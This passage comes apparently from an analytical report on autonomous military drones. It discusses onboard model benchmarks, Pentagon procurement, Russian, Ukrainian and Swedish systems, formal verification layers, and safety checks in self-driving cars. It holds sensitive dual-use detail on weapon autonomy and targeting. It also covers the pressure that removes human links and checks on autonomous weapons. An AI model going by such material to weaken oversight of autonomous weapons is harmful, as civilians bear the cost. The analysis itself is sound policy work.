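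Commanders can prepare for some of this by adding fallback clauses before launch, such as one that sends the drone home after ten minutes without contact. The software can check each clause in advance, but each one makes the planning problem larger, and none covers an event that nobody foresaw. For those events, the vehicle needs an onboard model that can choose a new course of action or write a new specification.

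Small models can do this to some extent, but slowly. Michelson, Muric and colleagues (2026), in *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment*, gave them 2,000 multiple-choice questions about drone missions. In one, a drone is searching a grid near an airport with poor satellite positioning, a 30 percent battery reserve and a crosswind that strengthens with height, and the model has to pick one of seven actions. These are the results on a Qualcomm robotics board:

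| Model | Correct | Typical time per decision | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41% | 4.0 s | 60 m |
| LFM2 2.6B | 68% | 6.3 s | 95 m |
| H2O Lightning 4B (100 questions only) | 80% | 16.8 s | 251 m |

On a Mac, the same three models took between 0.3 and 1 second. Michelson and colleagues point out that a drone waiting 17 seconds for an answer would keep flying its current plan in strong wind and on a limited battery. A 17-second delay may be acceptable for deciding whether to return to base, but it is far too slow for responding to a vehicle that has just come into view.

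H2O Lightning belongs to a new type of model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. Three other models of this type did well on the Mac but never answered a question on the board, for reasons that weren't apparent from their size. The conversion software didn't support one of the first model's operations, the converted version of the second gave slightly different probabilities from the original, and the board's software couldn't prepare the third to run.

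Even a model that can run on the vehicle may behave differently there. LFM2's overall score was almost the same on both machines, but it gave different answers on 224 of the 1,999 questions it processed, with the same model file and prompts. When the researchers repeated a sample of those questions, the differences came back every time. Testers therefore can't approve a model on a desktop computer and assume the drone will make the same choices. A pipeline that translates at the base avoids this problem for its language model, because the drone receives a finished formula.

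### Good reasoning with poor eyesight

The drone questions described each situation in words, including the altitude and battery level. A vehicle in the field has to work out much of its situation from images, and a model that reasons well about text may be bad at interpreting images.

*Synthesizing the Kill Chain* (Barkley, George and Barati Farimani, 2026) separately tested scene description and prioritization in four compact vision-language models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. The footage came from a video game, and a laptop stood in for a robot's computer. In each of five scenarios, a model described three scenes in writing. A fresh copy of the same model then decided from the descriptions alone which scene should have priority.

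Gemma3-12B chose correctly in one of five scenarios when it used its own descriptions, and in all five when it used accurate descriptions from a different model. The problem was its visual recognition, and in a separate test it labelled most of the intact vehicles as wrecks. The smaller Gemma3-4B failed in all five scenarios even with accurate descriptions, while two Qwen models succeeded in all five with either set of descriptions. Five scenarios is a very small sample, since a model that is right 55 percent of the time would get all five right about once in 20 attempts. Even so, Gemma3-12B's improvement from one correct choice to five is hard to attribute to chance alone.

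A pipeline's planner can reason perfectly from a wrong label, as in the example of the farmer's truck. A VLA has to recognise the same objects, and nothing suggests that also outputting movements would make it better at this than a network of similar size. The fault is easier to find in a pipeline, because a tester can replace the predicates, just as Barkley and colleagues could replace the text descriptions that came between seeing and deciding.

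The models were also too slow to watch a moving scene. They took 2 to 11 seconds per image, though a vehicle could still use them to double-check what a faster detector had found.

### When today's best models could fit on a drone

The broadest assessment of these limits is *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments*, which the research institute GovAI published in November 2026. It compares the ability and speed of general-purpose AI with those of human drone operators. It then compares the size, weight and power requirements of the chips the models need with what a drone can spare, and uses trends in model efficiency to project when more capable models will fit.

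GovAI concludes that no current model meets the human standard. Large models can make complex decisions that depend on context, but they are too slow for many fast drone tasks and haven't yet proved reliable when conditions vary. Small models are fast enough but too narrow for many battlefield decisions. More capable models also need heavier, more expensive chips that use more power. GovAI therefore expects the most sophisticated autonomy to appear first on a few large, expensive aircraft and on drones that use remote computers, and expects cheap, mass-produced drones to have simpler autonomy.

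The institute expects that, if current trends continue, models that match today's best will need at least another one to three years to fit on most drones. The main obstacle is memory. Qwen3-235B-A22B, which scored highest on the drone questions in the original tests at 84 percent, has 235 billion parameters. Even at 4 bits per parameter, it would need about 118 gigabytes, roughly 20 times what the Qualcomm board has available. H2O Lightning, with 4 billion parameters, scored 78 percent on the Mac, so much of the ability needed for a narrow task already fits in a small model. Fitting open-ended judgement into a small model will probably take longer.

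The estimate covers only when a drone could physically carry such a model. Getting the model to run fast enough and fly missions well could take longer. The wait affects the two designs unequally, because a pipeline can already use a frontier model to translate orders before launch. It needs frontier ability in the air only for recognising things and handling changes to orders. All of an end-to-end model's ability has to be on board or available over a radio link.

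The supply of chips and models may also influence the choice of design. Nvidia's Jetson computers are the most widely fielded for this purpose, and Russia and China use them too. American frontier AI companies keep their models' weights private and restrict military uses, so drone developers can't train those models further on military data. The best models with public weights are Chinese. GovAI suggests that American companies consider giving vetted defence firms freer access to their coding tools and building compact models for the military to buy. A pipeline depends less on this supply, because a translator for a fixed vocabulary can be small and a unit can train one itself.

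GovAI's main advice to the Pentagon is to try several types of model and ways of dividing the computing between the drone and the ground, because it is still unclear which will be most robust. The measurements above support that advice, since the better choice depends on the vehicle's size, its speed and how often its orders change. GovAI also wants the Pentagon to test autonomous systems against human standards of decision-making in harsh conditions, collect and share training data, and keep training large numbers of drone pilots. It thinks armed forces will probably field less robust systems before models meet the human standard, especially for non-lethal work and in places without civilians or friendly troops.

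## What armed forces have bought and fielded so far

If competition removes formal layers, the weapons that armed forces have already bought or used should show signs of it, but only where a formal layer existed to begin with. Three questions therefore matter for each system below: what translates the order, whether any software checks the result against a formal specification, and which parts are trained networks. Ministries and manufacturers rarely disclose whether there is such a check.

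Calling a weapon "autonomous" doesn't identify the kind of software that controls it. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. The definition concerns who picks the target, so it would cover a pipeline, an end-to-end model or something much simpler. InternetUA's *Без втручання людей. Шведський безпілотник зі ШІ сам обрав ціль* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the example of Israel's Harpy, which can find and attack radar transmitters by itself and has been in service since the 1990s. It entered service decades before anyone built a vision-language-action model (VLA).

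### The $100 million orchestrator challenge

Of the purchases described here, the Pentagon contest that produced the Line Bravo order is closest to a translate-then-execute pipeline. The Defense Innovation Unit announced it on 13 January 2026 together with the US Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. They wanted an orchestrator, software that turns a commander's order into tasks for several uncrewed vehicles. The software had to accept orders by voice, text or touch and work with vehicles of any make. The organisers offered up to $100 million and expected to make several awards.

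The guidance quoted by Breaking Defense also included the command "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", a diagonal formation. That order would be fairly easy to write as a formal specification, because the formation can be defined by distances and directions between vehicles. The guidance also required the software to show operators realistically which vehicles they could reach, "preventing false assumptions of control". For example, an operator who has sent a recall order to a jammed drone should be able to see that the drone hasn't received it.

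Entries closed 12 days after the announcement, and the companies selected had to be ready to start testing within 10 days. Harder stages, called sprints, were to follow over six months, and any company that failed a sprint would drop out. Emil Michael, the acting director of the Defense Innovation Unit, promised quick follow-on contracts to companies that delivered and said "we will move on" from those that couldn't.

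The published aims include behaviour that a person can understand, but neither the announcement nor the quoted guidance requires a formal specification or a proof. A summary by AI Spectrum India describes the desired commands as "valid, logged, auditable". A log would help investigators after a mistake, but "valid" could mean only that the command is in a format the vehicle accepts. A company could also meet General Donovan's demand that a human understand the system by having a language model describe the plan in English, without checking that the description is accurate.

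A formal layer could still help a company win if it caught mistranslated orders during the sprints, because the vehicles would complete more tasks and the judges would reward that regardless of their views on formal methods. But tests this short probably wouldn't reveal the benefit of a layer that mainly prevented rare accidents. A company would have to run more than 16 missions a day for six months, without changing its software, to complete the 3,000 failure-free missions calculated earlier.

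Language models were part of the contest from early on. In February, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reported that OpenAI had partnered with two of the companies selected. According to two unnamed people, its technology would only translate commanders' spoken orders into digital instructions, and would not operate the swarm, handle weapons or have authority over targets.

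This division of labour resembles the first half of a pipeline. Nobody has said publicly what form the instructions take or whether any software checks them against the order. If they are ordinary function calls, the design, like the language-controlled drones in the first section, has no formal layer. A model that only translates orders can still influence targeting. If a commander orders an attack on vehicles north of a bridge and the model writes "south", the software with authority over targets will search the wrong area.

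Google was among the successful applicants but withdrew. It notified the government on 11 February, after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had also submitted a proposal, during tense negotiations with the Pentagon over the company's limits on military uses of its technology. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to stop contractors, and any firms working with them, from doing business with Anthropic.

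These disputes were about what the software should be used for, so they don't indicate whether any bidder planned a formal layer. The contest went on without Google, which shows that one supplier's restraint may have little effect on a purchase. A contest could also go on without a company that insisted on slower, more thorough checking, unless the buyer required checking from every entrant.

On 19 November, the Pentagon announced progress in the programme, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). The announcement described software that lets one operator direct a mixed fleet in several domains, and linked the work to plans to field large numbers of cheap, expendable drones. Senior Chief Petty Officer Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL involved in the programme, said it put the operator "at the center of autonomous operations".

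The announcement named no winners, and the Pentagon said it would publish the results when the challenge was complete. The sprints had therefore run well past the original six months, perhaps because companies found the problem harder than the organisers expected or because the Pentagon extended the schedule. Until the results are published, outsiders cannot compare how often the different designs carried out an order correctly.

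### Other American purchases

A related experiment shows how hard it can be to tell from public accounts who chose a target. On 8 January 2026, in a test called Swarm Forge, one drone led three others in an attack on three simulated tanks. In the Pentagon's video, a narrator said the lead drone would identify what to hit. But Auterion, whose software coordinated the attack, told Breaking Defense that a human operator had designated the targets. Defence Industry Europe's *Auterion demonstrates live-fire drone swarm in U.S. test* reports Auterion's fuller account, in which the operator assigned objectives and authorised the use of force, while the software handled navigation, formation and guidance.

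The company is probably the better source on its own software, though it has a reason to stress human control. By its account, a person had already picked the targets, so the software had no sentence to translate. Auterion's Lorenz Meier said the aim was to get from decision to impact faster than an enemy can react. That aim gives a buyer a reason to shorten every step between decision and impact, including any check that takes noticeable time.

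The U.S. Army's trial of self-driving software on light trucks, in which Scout AI took part, was small by comparison. The three contracts totaled about $15.5 million, according to Defense Daily's *Forterra, Overland AI, Scout AI Nab Army Contracts For Autonomous Ground Vehicles* (2025). Forterra, another contractor, also supplies the self-driving software for ROGUE Fires, a vehicle already in production for the Marine Corps. The Army planned to use the trial to decide where else such software might be useful, and said it could transfer successful products directly to other ground vehicles. That would save time, but a safety argument made for one truck on one kind of route wouldn't automatically cover the next vehicle.

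Small drones are the largest purchase by number. The Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 from the top performers in the second contest of its Drone Dominance Program (Harper, *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program*, 2026). Adding a $300 computer to each drone would add about $18 million to the order. A geofence can usually run on the drone's existing flight controller, so manufacturers under pressure to cut prices should find it easier to keep simple limits than a formal layer that needs its own hardware.

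### Ukraine: software for the last stretch

CSIS, a Washington research institute, interviewed dozens of Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers for its study of Ukraine. It found that autonomy there was partial. Software recognised objects, tracked them and steered the drone over the last part of its flight, while people decided what to attack. The first fully uncrewed assault, near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, used dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered all the machines by remote control.

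Russian jamming explains much of the demand for autonomous navigation software, because a drone is most likely to lose its signal just before it hits. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raised the strike success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. The drone only has to hit within a "reasonable radius" of the target. If each attempt is independent, a 15 percent success rate means an average of nearly seven drones per hit, while a 75 percent rate means fewer than one and a half. This fits with CSIS's report that one or two drones can often do a job that used to take eight or nine.

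The size of the gain is uncertain. CSIS describes a three- to fourfold improvement, but the ranges it reports imply anything from 3.5 to 8 times, and some of its interviewees sell the technology. Even the low end would be a very large advantage. Training for drones with autonomous features also became much shorter, falling to between 30 minutes and a day.

For these systems, companies train compact networks on small datasets and sell them as modules that fit many kinds of drone. The operator selects the target and is the main safeguard. Ordinary control software then steers towards whatever the network is tracking. The operator gives no plain-language order that would need translating, and CSIS describes no formal specification.

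Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features in 2024, about half a percent of the nearly two million it built that year. Auterion alone has since shipped more than 30,000 of its Skynode Strike kits to Ukraine, according to Defense and Munitions. The latest events in the CSIS study date from December 2024, and the operator's role may have been shrinking since then. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) reports that former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in the summer of 2026 that Ukrainian forces were testing systems in Russian-annexed Crimea that select targets by themselves. Most machine vision in the war still takes over only after an operator has chosen a target.

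### Russia: V2U and Molniya

The strongest evidence that a fielded weapon has worked without an operator concerns V2U, the Russian drone mentioned in the previous section. In April 2026, CSIS concluded that Russia had "likely" used a fully autonomous system in combat. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS analysis, drew on official documents, more than 150 Russian Telegram channels, and interviews with Ukrainian soldiers, but no classified material.

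The V2U drone carries a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and flies 40 to 60 kilometres on batteries. It has a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer, which reportedly runs a trained object detector called YOLOv5. The drone stays low using a laser altimeter and stored terrain profiles, so it doesn't need satellite navigation. These are separate components, one of them learned, and nothing in the study suggests that a single network maps images and orders to movements. The study's account of V2U also doesn't mention a language model or a formal specification.

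The main evidence that V2U drones can operate fully autonomously comes from their wreckage. Those that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems for mobile phone networks, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external link. This is good evidence that nobody could have steered the later drones or called them off. It doesn't show how well they choose targets, and Ukraine could examine only the drones it recovered.

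The best-known incident is weaker evidence. In May 2025, seven V2U drones reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, then attacked together. CSIS treats this as a group decision by the drones, but drones recovered over the following two months still had modems, so an operator could have been involved. CSIS also suggests that the drones recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though it inferred this from images and can't confirm it.

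CSIS says that Russia kept developing V2U despite civilian casualties, but gives no number of dead or injured. The continued development is better documented. Engineers built a reconnaissance version with extra batteries and a parachute, and recovered software points to a future cargo version. The modem was also gone within six months of the May attack, so the developers didn't respond to the attack by giving a person more control.

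A later strike involved a different Russian drone, Molniya. On 6 July 2026, one exploded near a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Several outlets covered the case, including Semafor in Ruberry's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026), but the detailed accounts go back to a single *New York Times* investigation. Meduza lists the evidence that the drone had no operator:

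- The drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The drone flew in a group of about six, and none of them transmitted radio signals.
- Investigators found Jetson Orin computers inside.
- One computer was unencrypted. It held images of the terrain and code that showed which kinds of object the drone had learned to attack.

Investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and pick out a target there, such as a propane tank. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) reports that it failed to get round a building and exploded nearby without reaching a target. The account relies on officials and experts from Ukraine, a party to the war, and the two wrecks they showed reporters came from other drones. Nvidia did confirm that the photographed parts were its own.

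Bondar called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. That is hard to reconcile with the earlier casualties in the April study, unless those were injuries or deaths nobody could document.

A formal layer would probably not have saved these three people. The operators had chosen a petrol station in a city, so a correct specification of their order would have permitted the attack. Better obstacle avoidance might only have helped the drone reach the propane tanks. Checking that software follows an order protects civilians only if the order, or a standing limit that overrides it, includes protections for them.

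Molniya also shows how target selection can pass from person to machine within one family of weapons. It started as a volunteer project in garages and first appeared in combat in 2024. In the mass-produced versions that CSIS studied, an operator locks on to a target and the drone keeps following that patch of the image if the signal fails. Those versions don't classify what they follow, whereas the drones in Zaporizhzhia apparently classified objects and chose their own targets.

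Price helps explain why Russia experiments with this drone rather than a more refined one. The first Molniya reportedly cost about $300, and a version with better cameras and a satellite link about $5,000, compared with around $50,000 for the Lancet, an established Russian attack drone. In September 2025, Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 twin-engined Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets. A Jetson Orin costs a few hundred dollars, so adding one could double the price of the basic model. Russian forces are evidently willing to consider that expense in return for a drone that jamming can't stop. A formal layer would have to offer them a comparable benefit.

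Some Russian claims of autonomy do not hold up, so a count of autonomous weapons based on manufacturers' brochures would be far too high. A Lancet operator described an AI feature that takes over during the final approach, but Ukrainian specialists who studied footage of one well-known strike thought a person was steering. The company Kronshtadt promised an aircraft that would command a swarm of ten drones, but CSIS found no sign that anyone had fielded it.

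### Sweden: a drawn boundary and a self-destruct rule

A Swedish test is the clearest example of a simple limit on a drone that picks its own target. The drone flew in January on a snow-covered range at Karlskoga, and the test was reported in September 2026. According to InternetUA, the drone spotted several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it with explosives. Amir reported in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (2026) that the drone relied on a map drawn by people.

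The developer's own account, Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026), explains what was learned and what was not. A small trained network finds and classifies vehicles. Ordinary software then does the rest:

1. It estimates where each vehicle is, from the vehicle's known size and its apparent size in the image.
2. It ranks the vehicles with a weighted formula whose criteria the users can set for each mission.
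3. If the chosen vehicle disappears from view, it flies to the last known position and keeps looking.
4. Once the vehicle reappears, a conventional feedback controller steers towards it 30 to 50 times a second.

This is almost the opposite of an end-to-end model, although the drone is fully autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. People set the mission directly, so there was no sentence to translate. Scaleout reports no formal proof, but each module has a clear input and output, so a formal layer would be fairly easy to add.

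Even enforcing a drawn boundary can depend partly on the trained network. The distance to a vehicle is roughly f × H ÷ h, where f is a constant for the camera, H is the vehicle's real height and h is its height in the image. If f is 1,000 pixels, a vehicle 3 metres tall that takes up 10 pixels is 300 metres away. If the network mistakes it for a type 6 metres tall, the software places it at 600 metres. A vehicle outside the permitted area could then appear to be inside it. A limit on the drone's own position would avoid this error, but the public accounts don't specify which kind of limit the test used.

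There is also little evidence for the boundary. Scaleout doesn't mention a drawn area in its account, and it identifies the aircraft as the Airolit S1, not the BAE Systems drone described in press reports. BAE Systems Bofors left the strike out of its press release about the three-day event. Scaleout stresses that the drone can work without a connection, but InternetUA reports that the link stayed on throughout and that a pilot was on standby but wasn't needed.

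So the boundary held in a system that chose its own target, but under easy conditions. Nobody was jamming the drone or moving targets just out of reach, and no commander had lost soldiers because of the boundary. Scaleout's software can also send new versions of the trained detector to whole groups of drones automatically, and can combine what different battalions' detectors have learned. The set of objects that the drone treats as targets could therefore grow while the map stayed the same.

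Sweden has since bought weapons with stricter rules. In January 2026, its defence ministry allocated 4 billion kronor ($423 million) to drones for delivery by 2028, according to Army Technology. One purchase pairs a reconnaissance drone with an attack drone called Raptor, made by the Danish company Nordic Wing. The reconnaissance drone passes on an image and a position, a person confirms the handover, and Raptor then follows the target by itself. The company told Nordic Defence Sector that Raptor destroys itself in the air if it can't find its target, runs low on power, has a critical fault or loses its radio link for a long time.

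These conditions would fit into one line of temporal logic:

`ALWAYS ((no_target OR low_power OR fault OR link_lost) IMPLIES EVENTUALLY destroyed)`

A real version of the rule would need a time limit, and the company hasn't said whether anyone has formally verified it. In peacetime, the clause about the radio link would waste almost no drones. Under the kind of jamming common in Ukraine, it could destroy many drones that were about to hit a legitimate target, and a commander would soon ask for a longer time limit or for the clause to be removed. V2U's developers faced the same jamming and chose to do without a radio link.

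### Who could protect or weaken a formal layer

Directive 3000.09 is the American rule most likely to keep some limits in place. In the January 2023 edition, the Pentagon required designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A weapon also had to complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or else stop or ask for new instructions. A safety filter can enforce both the time and area limits. The directive also called for rigorous verification and realistic testing, and for new tests after any changes to confirm that critical safety features still worked.

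None of this requires formal proof. "Verification" in the directive can mean ordinary testing, and the officials who review each weapon have considerable discretion over what counts as "appropriate". The Deputy Secretary could also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, although a legal review was still required.

That waiver matters more now that the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* has put all of the Pentagon's uncrewed and autonomous programmes under one manager, who reports directly to the Deputy Secretary. According to the memorandum, the United States has been slow to field such systems at scale. The Deputy Secretary, who could waive a review, is now also the direct superior of the manager responsible for buying faster. This might never lead to a waiver, but it makes decisions about waivers less separate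 from the effort to buy faster.

The Pentagon also has fewer people to check the results. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office that oversees operational testing cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. Formal methods might help a small office, because testers could reuse a proof about a geofence for every new version of a drone. But judging whether a proof covers the right things takes specialists, and the office will probably find them hard to hire after such a cut.

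On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced another new body, the Autonomous Warfare Command, to bring the military's drone operations together (Vincent, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026). In December, DefenseScoop reported on an internal memo that sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. A single command could require every orchestrator to produce orders in one checkable format, which would spread the cost over many systems, or it could reject such a format for all of them because it takes too long.

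International rules are further off. Governments meeting at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing rules for autonomous weapons, after 13 years of talks. According to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, experts have two years to draft a text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding. Rules that applied to all sides would weaken the argument that restraint only helps the enemy, but the United States and Russia have resisted binding ones. The drafting period is also very long compared with the few months in which the V2U drone went from having a modem to having none.

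### Pressure for speed, with little to erode

The systems compare as follows:

| System | How it receives its task | Known formal check | Trained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator challenge | A language model translates speech in at least two entries | None disclosed | Language model; the rest undisclosed |
| Swarm Forge | An operator designates targets, according to Auterion | None disclosed | Undisclosed |
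| Ukrainian guidance modules | An operator picks a target | None described | Recognition and tracking |
| V2U | Planned route, set before launch | None described | Object detector |
| Molniya in Zaporizhzhia | An operator programs a destination | None described | Target recognition |
| Scaleout's drone | People set the mission and reportedly draw the area | An area limit, with no known proof | Object detector |
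| Raptor | A person confirms a target found by another drone | Self-destruct rules, with no known proof | Undisclosed |

No armed force is publicly known to have fielded a system that translates plain-language orders into a formal specification and checks its plans against it, so the public record can't show whether such a layer erodes. An army might be keeping a verified component secret. Russian drones are unusual because Russia's enemies take them apart and publish what they find. Most of what is known about the Western systems comes from their makers and buyers.

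The record does show strong pressure for speed. The Russian drones lost the operator's link first, and without it no one could stop an attack. This agrees with the part of the erosion argument that expects slow human steps to be removed before quick automatic ones. Jamming was a bigger cause than the desire for speed, because a drone that waits for permission over a blocked channel may never receive it. A formal layer on board wouldn't depend on that channel, so the same pressure wouldn't necessarily lead to its removal.

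None of the combat drones described here is known to use an end-to-end model, so the record gives no more support to the view that such models will win. The drones' makers put a small trained detector inside ordinary navigation and control software, probably because it is cheap, runs on a computer costing a few hundred dollars and is good enough. A formal limit could be added at the existing interface between the detector's labels and the software that acts on them.

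For now, the pressures that could weaken a formal layer are more likely to stop anyone from building one. A company that spends three months on a specification language and a checker may miss the first sprint, and a buyer who never asked for proof won't notice that it is missing. Buyers' next obvious opportunity to require proof is in the follow-on contracts to the orchestrator challenge. Adding the requirement then would be much easier than later fitting a checker to thousands of vehicles whose software was never designed to output its orders.

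## Whether checkable designs have kept up in self-driving cars and general AI

Military purchases can't yet show whether a formal layer would survive competition. The closest evidence comes from self-driving cars, where modular and end-to-end designs already compete for customers. A company that gives up too much performance to keep its cars checkable should lose business to one that doesn't. The comparison covers only the driving, because passengers pick their destination on a map, so no language model has to turn an order into a formula.

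### What four companies have built

Early self-driving cars used a separate program for each job, such as detecting pedestrians or telling when a traffic light turned green. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) dismisses that arrangement as "modular spaghetti". Waymo now uses a few large learned models, which take in data from cameras, radar, laser sensors (lidar) and detailed maps. Large "teacher" models learn to drive first, then train smaller "student" models that can run in the car. A vision-language model adds hints about unusual scenes, such as a police officer's hand signals, but it is too slow to control the car.

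Waymo also does not rely on the learned driver alone. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a separate onboard validation layer that checks each path the driving model proposes against physical limits and traffic law, and intervenes if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, defends this caution in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026): "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate."

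Waymo describes this layer as AI-based, with techniques that include reinforcement learning, and offers no proof that it catches every violation. A learned checker may recognise dangers that nobody could write as a formula, but engineers have to test it by trial as well.

Tesla has gone further towards a single network. Its AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the company used to prefer explicit modules because they were easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult", according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. For example, a programmer would have to specify when avoiding a deep puddle is worth crossing into an empty oncoming lane, and then do the same for countless similar choices. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his view that a network can learn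 such judgements from real driving.

Tesla therefore scrapped its older code. Kurek's *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* describes models that control the company's wheeled and legged robots from "pixels-to-actuation", or straight from camera images to movements. Tesla hasn't publicly described a separate checker like Waymo's, so outsiders can't tell what limits the network operates under.

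Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies chips and driving software to carmakers, uses learned networks extensively and checks planned movements against explicit mathematical rules. It opposes putting everything into a single giant network, arguing that developers of such a network have to balance every update carefully and that even large language models now tend to work as components of larger systems.

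Early in 2026 Nvidia, which sells computers and software to carmakers, released Alpamayo, an open driving model that outputs a path for the car and written reasoning for that path. In the software Nvidia supplies for production cars, a learned end-to-end system drives the car while a conventional safety system runs in parallel and can restrain it.

The companies are converging on learned driving, as advocates of end-to-end models predicted. Three of the four also keep a separate check on the learned part's proposals, and none has returned to planning from a complete list of hand-written conditions. This is evidence for using the combined design in uncrewed military vehicles rather than the full translate-then-execute pipeline. But taxis never receive long or conditional orders, on which pipelines have done best in experiments, so they provide little evidence about which design handles those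 orders better.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Mobileye's rules are the clearest example of a formal limit in this market. Three of its researchers, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua, published them in 2017 as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules define a careful driver's duties to other road users, covering safe distances ahead and to the side, right of way, and caution where something blocks the view.

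The rule for following another car assumes a bad but plausible case. The car in front suddenly brakes as hard as it can. The car behind takes a moment to respond and may even be accelerating during that time, then brakes at some minimum rate. The smallest safe gap is:

d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time and a is its greatest acceleration during that time. The rear car then brakes at b_min or harder, and the front car brakes at b_max at most. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last is the shortest distance in which the front car could stop. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

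Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). The rear car responds in half a second, may accelerate at 2 m/s² until then, and brakes at 4 m/s² or harder. The front car can brake at up to 8 m/s². The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres. The result depends heavily on how hard engineers assume their own car will brake:

| Assumed minimum braking of the rear car | Required gap | Time to cover the gap at 20 m/s |
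|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 40 m | 2.0 s |
| 6 m/s² | 22 m | 1.1 s |
| 8 m/s² | 13 m | 0.6 s |

The first row matches the two-second gap that many driving instructors recommend. A company whose cars seemed too timid in traffic could switch to the second row, and an inspector who looked only at the formula would see no change. The switch would weaken the rule in the same way that broadening a predicate does in a drone, so the inspector would also need to check the value of b_min.

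When the gap becomes too small, RSS requires a "proper response". The rear car may accelerate at no more than *a* during its response time, and must then brake at *b_min* or harder until the gap is safe again. This works like the backup manoeuvre in a safety filter. If every car followed the rules and measured its surroundings correctly, none would collide. A car that follows the rules can still be hit by one that doesn't, but it shouldn't cause a crash itself.

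The formula would transfer easily to a supply robot following a crewed truck, but it would require long gaps at speed on a bad road. On an icy track, the robot might be able to brake at only 1 m/s², while the truck could brake at 2 m/s². With the other values unchanged, the robot would have to stay 131 metres behind at 20 metres per second, or 41 metres behind at 10. A convoy commander who wanted the vehicles closer together would have to slow down or override the limit.

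RSS also needs the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, which come from the car's sensors. If the software fails to detect a stationary lorry, RSS cannot check the car's distance from it.

### Miles, crashes and recalls

Waymo is far ahead in driverless distance, with more than 200 million miles by August 2026. The company says its cars are involved in 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

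On an earnings call in July, Elluswamy said Tesla's robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). Waymo had driven over 500 times as far. Even if "notable" covers every serious crash, 380,000 miles without one shows with 95 percent confidence only that such crashes happen less than once in about 127,000 miles. Human drivers go much further than that between serious crashes, so Tesla's figure can't show whether its robotaxis are safer or more dangerous than people.

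Later reports give crashes but no mileage. Tesla's Cybercab, a purpose-built robotaxi, had eight crashes in its first two months of service, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). The Turkish site Webtekno breaks them down in *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Four happened during driverless service, at about 8 km/h or less. The two that caused injuries happened in faster tests with a driver aboard. The count means little without the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate.

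Tesla's software does most of its driving in private cars, where a person supervises it and remains responsible. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counts 950 crashes with airbags deployed from January to September, 414 of them off the highway. The off-highway count rose 186 percent from a year earlier, and the highway count rose 160 percent. Motorhead, a frequent critic of Tesla, says crashes have risen faster than miles driven, while Tesla says its supervised software has nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers.

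Neither claim isolates the effect of the design, because a supervising driver prevents some crashes and, through inattention, fails to prevent others. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more deadly crashes in federal records. Those records group Tesla's older Autopilot with its newer Full Self-Driving software, and redactions make it hard for outsiders to establish what happened.

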